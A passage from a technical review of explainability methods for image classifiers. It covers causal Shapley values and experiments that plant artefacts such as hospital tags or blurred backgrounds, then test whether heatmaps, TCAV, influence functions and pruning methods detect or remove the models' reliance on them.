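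Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also call for clearer definitions. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three major machine-learning conferences. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. These numbers are rough, since the model's answers matched a human reader's in only 88% of a sample of 25. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

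They discuss the objection that useful methods can come before theory, as happened in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because predictions kept improving, and that explainability has no equivalent. The disagreement about the card supports this reply, because two researchers could test the same method on the same model and reach opposite verdicts unless they first agree on whether the card should get a score.

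### The causal objection

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that data and a model are not enough to interpret scores for several inputs together, and that the analyst also needs to know what causes what. In their example, a doctor tests patients for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patients have eaten breakfast. Glucose depends on both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the meal:

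$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

Here G is glucose, C is grams of carbohydrate, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. 15% of patients have diabetes. If a patient's glucose is 125, her probability of diabetes is 96% if she ate 20 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast but 3% if she ate 60 grams, because the larger meal accounts for the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes. This is collider bias, a misleading association between two causes that appears when the analyst holds their common effect fixed.

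The proposed cc-Shapley values change how the other inputs enter the calculation. Instead of observing their values, the analyst asks what would happen if someone had set them from outside:

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

The score of input X_j averages this quantity over sets S of other inputs, with the usual Shapley weights. If a doctor set glucose to 125 with an infusion, the reading would carry no information about breakfast or diabetes, so the meal would get a score of zero. For the patient who ate 20 grams, the ordinary scores are 0.36 for glucose and 0.44 for carbohydrates, and the cc-Shapley scores are 0.36 and 0. The cc-Shapley scores no longer add up to the difference between her risk and the average risk, so the method lacks a property that many users value.

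Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations are known. Ordinary Shapley values were negative for many high readings of one protein, although that protein, considered alone, was positively associated with the target. The cc-Shapley values agreed better with this association.

The method needs a causal diagram, which analysts rarely have, and many fitted models. With eight inputs, each one has 128 sets of other inputs to consider. The method is also unsuitable for raw images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next. It describes the data, so it would not tell the grower whether her model uses the card. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) draws a more modest conclusion from the same difficulty, that attributions can suggest hypotheses but causal claims need separate evidence.

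### Telling a shortcut from a noise reference or a conspicuous background

When a heatmap highlights the background, the model may be using it as a shortcut or as a reference for removing noise, or the heatmap may highlight it only because it is conspicuous. The table shows what to expect from four tests in the simplest cases. In a "balanced test set", the background is equally common in both classes but still varies naturally with the rest of the picture.

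| Test | Shortcut | Noise reference | Merely conspicuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the background between the classes | Differs | Does not differ | May or may not differ |
| Edit only the background | Output changes | Output changes | Output hardly changes |
| Use a balanced test set | Performance falls | Performance stays the same | Performance stays the same |
| Retrain without the background, then use the balanced test set | Performance stays the same or improves | Performance falls | Performance stays the same |

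Editing the background shows whether the model uses it, but can't distinguish a shortcut from a noise reference. Comparing the classes can, if the analyst also checks combinations of inputs, such as the date and the camera. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) gives a formal basis for combining the two kinds of evidence. It shows that a model that predicts the class from the measurements and one that predicts the measurements from the class reveal more about causes together than either does alone.

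The grower can also photograph the same infected leaf at noon and in the evening to change the light. Both readings rise by the same amount, so the output of x₁ − x₂ stays the same. If the model had instead learned that pictures of infected leaves tend to be yellowish all over, the output would change.

A network can react to anything unfamiliar in an edited image, as the networks trained without logos did, so replacing a background with another one from the training data is safer than using a grey patch. A background can also have two roles. If the grower photographed most of the infected leaves in the evening, the card would both correct for the light and carry some information about the class.

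This distinction determines whether to remove a highlighted input. Removing a shortcut makes the model more reliable on new pictures, but if the grower threw away the card because a heatmap highlighted it, her accuracy would fall from 100% to 84%.

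## Experiments that plant a known artefact and test whether explanations find it

Nobody knew beforehand what the horse or X-ray classifiers relied on, so researchers could not check the heatmaps against a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer by planting an artefact in the training data, as Clark and colleagues did with the logo on cats and dogs. They can then test whether explanations distinguish a model that uses the artefact from one that does not.

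### Making a model depend on an artefact

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. They wanted to find out whether explanations would alert her.

They used hand X-rays for estimating the maturity of a child's bones, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they picked one class and added an artefact (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to its training pictures.

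A network trained on such pictures might still ignore the artefact, so they measured each network's dependence on it with a "spurious score". They took test pictures that the network did not assign to the chosen class and added the artefact. The score is the fraction that the network then assigned to that class, so if 360 out of 400 pictures switch, the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious (here, dependent) if its score was above 0.85, and normal (here, clean) if its scores were below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. The experiment leaves out networks between the two thresholds, which are probably common in practice and harder to diagnose.

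The researchers tested three types of explanation. The first was heatmaps from four gradient-based methods. The second was TCAV, which measures whether a concept chosen by the user, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", raises a class's score. The user supplies pictures that show the concept, and TCAV finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other pictures, then calculates how the class score changes along it. The third was influence functions, which rank the training pictures by their estimated effect on the network's error for one test picture.

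### Heatmaps for a visible tag and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues scored the heatmaps with a structural similarity index. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For a network that depends on the tag, the ideal heatmap of a tagged picture highlights only the tag. The table gives the range over the four heatmap methods.

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
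|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged pictures: dependent network and ideal heatmap | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| Tagged pictures: clean network and ideal heatmap | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.63 | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| Untagged pictures: dependent and clean networks | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.32 to 0.66 | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| Blurred pictures: dependent network and ideal heatmap | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.35 |

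The first row shows that heatmaps can reveal a visible tag when the picture being explained contains it. The second row shows false alarms, where heatmaps from clean networks often resembled the ideal map for a network that uses the tag, although clean networks do not use it. With plain gradients on the dog pictures, the clean network's similarity to that map was higher than the dependent network's, at 0.76 against 0.71. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that a conspicuous object scores highly whatever the network has learned.

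The third row simulates the engineer's situation if none of her pictures has a tag. A high value means that the two networks produce similar heatmaps, so nothing would alert her. Most of the values are fairly low, meaning the heatmaps differ. But separately trained networks usually produce somewhat different heatmaps anyway, so to interpret these values one would need to know how similar the heatmaps of two clean networks are. The engineer also has no clean network for comparison, so she would have to notice a fault using only the dependent network's heatmaps of untagged pictures.

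The last row suggests that heatmaps largely miss a blurred background, even when the user knows to look for it. An appendix table in the same paper lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the size of this failure is uncertain. Some failure is plausible, because blur removes detail and leaves no distinct object to highlight.

### Concepts and influential training pictures

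When the researchers tested the artefacts themselves as concepts, TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as particular joints in the hand, a statistical test found no difference between the dependent and clean networks. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it tests only the concepts a user thinks to include.

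Influence functions have a similar limitation. For a tagged test picture, more of the top-ranked training pictures had tags when the network depended on the artefact, but the user has to choose a tagged picture and notice what the training pictures have in common. A standard quality measure for such rankings, the number of top-ranked training pictures in the same class as the test picture, was misleading. It improved when the network depended on the artefact, as expected, since all the tagged training pictures belonged to one class.

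### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of the participants about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean, uninformed | Clean, informed | Dependent, uninformed | Dependent, informed |
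|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants who saw TCAV scores had a median on the "don't recommend" side for the dependent network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who did not know about the artefact. That is fair if detection means rejecting the network. But uninformed participants who saw heatmaps gave the dependent network a 3 and the clean one a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The heatmaps may have made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject a faulty classifier. People who saw influential training pictures gave both networks the same middling rating.

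Only 51 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Specialists might do better, particularly radiologists looking at X-rays, but they would still have to think to look for the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found limited benefits from explanations. In one from 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its answers on new pictures.

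### When a trained classifier reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that similarity values are hard to interpret and can't be used to compare heatmaps with other types of explanation. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, the similarity to the ideal map was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for a perfect heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the index evidently depends a good deal on how researchers apply it.

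Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second classifier on the explanations. For each artefact, they trained 100 dependent and 100 clean networks. They taught the second classifier to tell the two kinds apart using labelled explanations from 140 of these networks, then tested it on explanations from the other 60. Its test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and a score of 0.5 is chance level.

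In theory, the classifier's lowest possible average loss, measured in bits, has a simple form when both kinds of network are equally common:

$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{dependent}},P_{\text{clean}})$$

D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. If half of the dependent networks' heatmaps highlight a stripe and the other half look like those of clean networks, the divergence is 0.31, the lowest possible loss is 0.69 bits, and the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time. Real classifiers rarely came close enough to the lowest loss to give a good estimate of the divergence, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

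They tested a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture, on two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | Stripe | Noise | 3dshapes: square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

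All the scores are above 0.5, so the explanations contain information about the dependence. On 3dshapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time, even with heatmaps of pictures that had no artefact and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues point out that a person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

The two papers are compatible, because they count different things as detection:

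| | Adebayo and colleagues, user study | Cardozo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A person | A trained classifier |
| Prior knowledge | None, or a warning about possible artefacts | Labelled explanations from 140 networks |
| Detection | Refusing to recommend the dependent network | Labelling explanations from new networks correctly |

The word "unknown" in the second paper's title is a slight overstatement. The pictures may not show the artefact, but the second classifier learned from networks that depended on the same artefact. An engineer who could train 100 networks that depend on a hospital tag would already suspect the tag. A harder test would train the second classifier on networks that depend on squares and stripes, then apply it to networks that depend on noise.

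Training on altered pictures may change a network's gradients in general. The second classifier could be detecting this change, rather than dependence on the artefact, when it scores near-perfectly on pictures without the artefact. Researchers could check this by training the clean networks on data in which the artefact is equally common in every class, as Clark and colleagues did with their logo.

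### Traffic signs in typical and random surroundings

A classifier should not rely on a tag or stripe, but it is less clear whether it should use the background. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a sound classifier's highest importance scores fall on the object. They rendered six datasets of German traffic signs, each with 82 kinds of sign, 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. Three datasets showed signs in their typical surroundings, such as the countryside for a wild animal warning, and the other three used random surroundings. Within each set of three, the camera faced the sign directly in one dataset, varied moderately in angle in another and varied strongly in the third.

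They trained three network designs and explained them with SHAP and with GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a network's late layers. They measured the share of the positive scores that lay on the sign. All the test images showed signs from the front in typical surroundings. The table gives the results for networks that had also trained on frontal images.

| Network | SHAP, trained on random surroundings | SHAP, typical surroundings | GradCAM, random surroundings | GradCAM, typical surroundings |
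|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

With SHAP, training on typical surroundings slightly increased the background's share of the score. For ConvNeXt-Small, the share rose from 34% to 37%, so most of it was present even when the network trained on random surroundings, which carried no information about the sign. The network made a larger difference than the surroundings. A ResNet50 trained on typical surroundings still had more of its score on the sign than a ConvNeXt-Small trained on random ones, so no single threshold could separate the two kinds of training. With GradCAM, the background's share for ConvNeXt-Small fell after training on typical surroundings.

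The surroundings hardly affected accuracy. On signs in random surroundings, ConvNeXt-Small was right 99.83% of the time after training on random surroundings and 99.80% after training on typical ones, a difference of about 15 images in 49,200. On signs in typical surroundings, the network trained on typical surroundings was ahead by 0.01 percentage points. These small advantages were consistent across designs and repeated runs, so the networks did use the surroundings, but only slightly. The experiment therefore tests whether heatmaps reveal a very weak dependence, unlike the strong one in the experiments with tags, and it can't show how well heatmaps would expose a serious fault.

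Varying the camera angle had no consistent effect on the heatmaps, and Sielemann and colleagues found only weak support for their expectation that more varied angles would draw attention to the edges of the sign. The number of sign shapes mattered more. Training networks on signs of one shape raised the share of the SHAP score on the sign by 0.03 to 0.08, while random surroundings raised it by at most 0.026. They suggest that a network facing several shapes uses the background to find the sign's outline, which is legitimate. The single-shape networks also had only 25 kinds of sign to distinguish instead of 82, which may explain part of the difference.

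*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) introduces a dataset in which the background is much more useful for predicting the class. It has 4,096 generated pictures of four types of vehicle in four environments. During training, each type appears in two environments, and two types share each pair of environments. The pairs are swapped at test time. A classifier that used only the environment could be right half the time in training but would always be wrong in the test. A drop in accuracy on this dataset would therefore be much easier to interpret than a small shift in a heatmap.

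### When the user and the explanation agree

An explanation can also look right because the user has no pictures that contain the artefact. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider someone who receives a horse classifier from another developer but has only untagged photographs. The heatmaps correctly highlight horses, and the user approves them. The classifier can still mistake a cat for a horse if the photograph has a copyright tag, and more heatmaps of the untagged photographs would not reveal this.

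They propose to weaken whatever the approved explanations do not need. Their method, explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), looks for new weights that keep the explanations on the user's pictures close to the original ones while making the network less sensitive overall. In its simplest form, this means multiplying the output of each neuron i by a factor:

$$c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}$$

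Here a_i is the neuron's activation, the average is over the user's pictures, and λ sets the strength of the pruning. If λ is 1, a neuron that responds to horses with an average squared activation of 4 keeps 80% of its output. A neuron that responds to tags, with an average of 0.01 on untagged pictures, keeps 1%.

The rule can't distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature that is rare. If another neuron responds to horses seen from behind, with an activation of 2 in one picture out of 100 and 0 in the rest, its average squared activation is 0.04, so the rule keeps only 4% of its output. A single neuron may also respond to both horses and tags, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, converts the activations into their main directions of variation and then prunes those.

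Linhardt and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, skin photographs and ImageNet. They gave each method up to 700 different clean pictures per class, then compared accuracy on clean test pictures with accuracy when every test picture had the artefact. For digits, the artefact was a three-pixel mark in the corner of many eights. Adding it to every test picture lowered the original network's accuracy by about 30%, while the pruned networks did almost equally well with and without it. Some of the skin photographs showed coloured patches, and no method completely removed the network's dependence on them. Only PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on pictures with patches by more than ten percentage points. Further training on clean pictures had almost no effect on the skin photographs, which shows that training without an artefact does not necessarily remove a network's dependence on it.

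On ImageNet, PCA-EGEM did best on most tasks with a watermark on cartons, but no method helped with a grey frame around pictures of mountain bikes, where the original dependence was small. EGEM also did less well with artefacts that do not simply add something to the picture. This weakness matters because one such artefact, the blurred background, was also the one that heatmaps missed.

The user can't choose the best pruning strength by experiment, because that would require pictures with the unknown artefact. Linhardt and colleagues instead suggest accepting a loss of 1 to 5 percentage points in accuracy on clean pictures. This may be a worthwhile precaution for a model from an unknown source, but it provides no evidence that there was a shortcut.

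### Finding and correcting artefacts with very few exceptions

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which pictures contained the planted artefact. Delzer and Bender tested whether they could recover this information with SpRAy, the heatmap clustering method that exposed the horse tags, and use it to correct a network. Two of their five datasets had planted artefacts. One showed small squares whose background brightness correlated with the class, and the other showed faces with a watermark that was usually bolder if the person was smiling. The other three used sex as a cue for blond hair, the hospital as a cue for tumours, and size as a cue for the stage of egg follicles. The follicle dataset had one version and the other four had two each, one with a single rare group and one with two, for a total of nine settings. Each rare group had only eight training pictures, except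 in the follicle dataset.

They compared five corrections: group DRO, deep feature reweighting, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual distillation. Deep feature reweighting refits the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. P-ClArC is the projection that Anders and colleagues used to neutralise a direction in the activations, while RR-ClArC continues training with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual distillation needs no group labels. The table gives average group accuracies, and its last column uses groups that SpRAy found.

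| Correction | Nine settings, true groups | Five settings, true groups | Same five, SpRAy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The methods that use explanations did better on average, but the comparison favours them. Counterfactual distillation again had an oracle as its teacher, and Bender is one of its developers. Deep feature reweighting normally uses separate data, but here it had to reuse training pictures that most of the networks had already memorised. Group DRO started from a trained network, although researchers usually apply it from the start of training. Other studies report large gains for these two methods with hundreds of pictures per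 rare group, but those gains did not appear here, with only eight per group.

The last column covers only the five settings in which SpRAy produced usable groups. It worked almost perfectly for background brightness but not at all for sex. Its poor result on the watermark was surprising, given its success with the horse tags. In one version of the smiling task, ten of the unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in the bold-watermark group, but only six belonged there. In the other version, it found no usable groups. Unlike the horse tag, which is either present or absent, this watermark was on every picture and varied continuously in strength.

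Automatic clustering almost never gave good results, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries of even the usable groups by hand after trying many settings. They knew what they were looking for and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have done the same. SpRAy also found artefacts that nobody had planted. It grouped some tumour slides by a black bar that happened to appear only on healthy tissue, and it grouped faces by background colour. These clusters count as failures in the experiment, but in practice they might have been useful warnings.

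Choosing between corrected networks was just as hard, as one would expect with two validation pictures per rare group. For the smiling task with SpRAy's groups, the 20 versions of RR-ClArC that scored best on the validation data had widely varying test scores. The one with the top validation score reached 57.0% on the test data, although another of the 20 did about as well as the best network trained with true groups. With follicles, RR-ClArC scored 79.8% using true groups and 68.8% using SpRAy's. The uncorrected network scored 72.5%, so a correction based on a wrong diagnosis can make a network worse.

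### From a suspicion to a tested fault

These experiments support using an explanation as a first step. Suppose the engineer with the arthritis network sees high scores on the hospital tag in some heatmaps. Clean networks can produce such heatmaps too, so she has only a suspicion. If the heatmaps look fine, she should still ask how the hospital collected the X-rays and whether tags, scanners or sharpness differ between grades of arthritis.

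She then needs a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the tag makes the network predict grade 2". She can then work out which pictures to explain and for which class. Adebayo and colleagues recommend explaining pictures that contain the suspected artefact and calculating the scores for the class associated with it. If she uses TCAV, the tag has to be one of the concepts.

Next she edits the input, as others did when they removed the copyright tag from a horse picture. She could paste the tag onto 200 untagged X-rays that the network assigns to other grades. If 170 of them switch to grade 2, the spurious score is 0.85. She should also repeat the test with an unrelated label of the same size in the same place. If only six X-rays switch with this label, the tag itself is responsible, but if 150 switch, the network may be reacting to any unfamiliar object. To test for blur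 or sharpness, she would alter whole pictures.

The edit shows that the network responds to the tag, but not how well it would work without one. To find out, she can retrain it on X-rays with the tags removed and test both networks on X-rays from another hospital, where any tags are unrelated to the grade. If the retrained network does better there, removing the tags was worthwhile. If both do badly, the network may rely on another shortcut, and she needs a new hypothesis.
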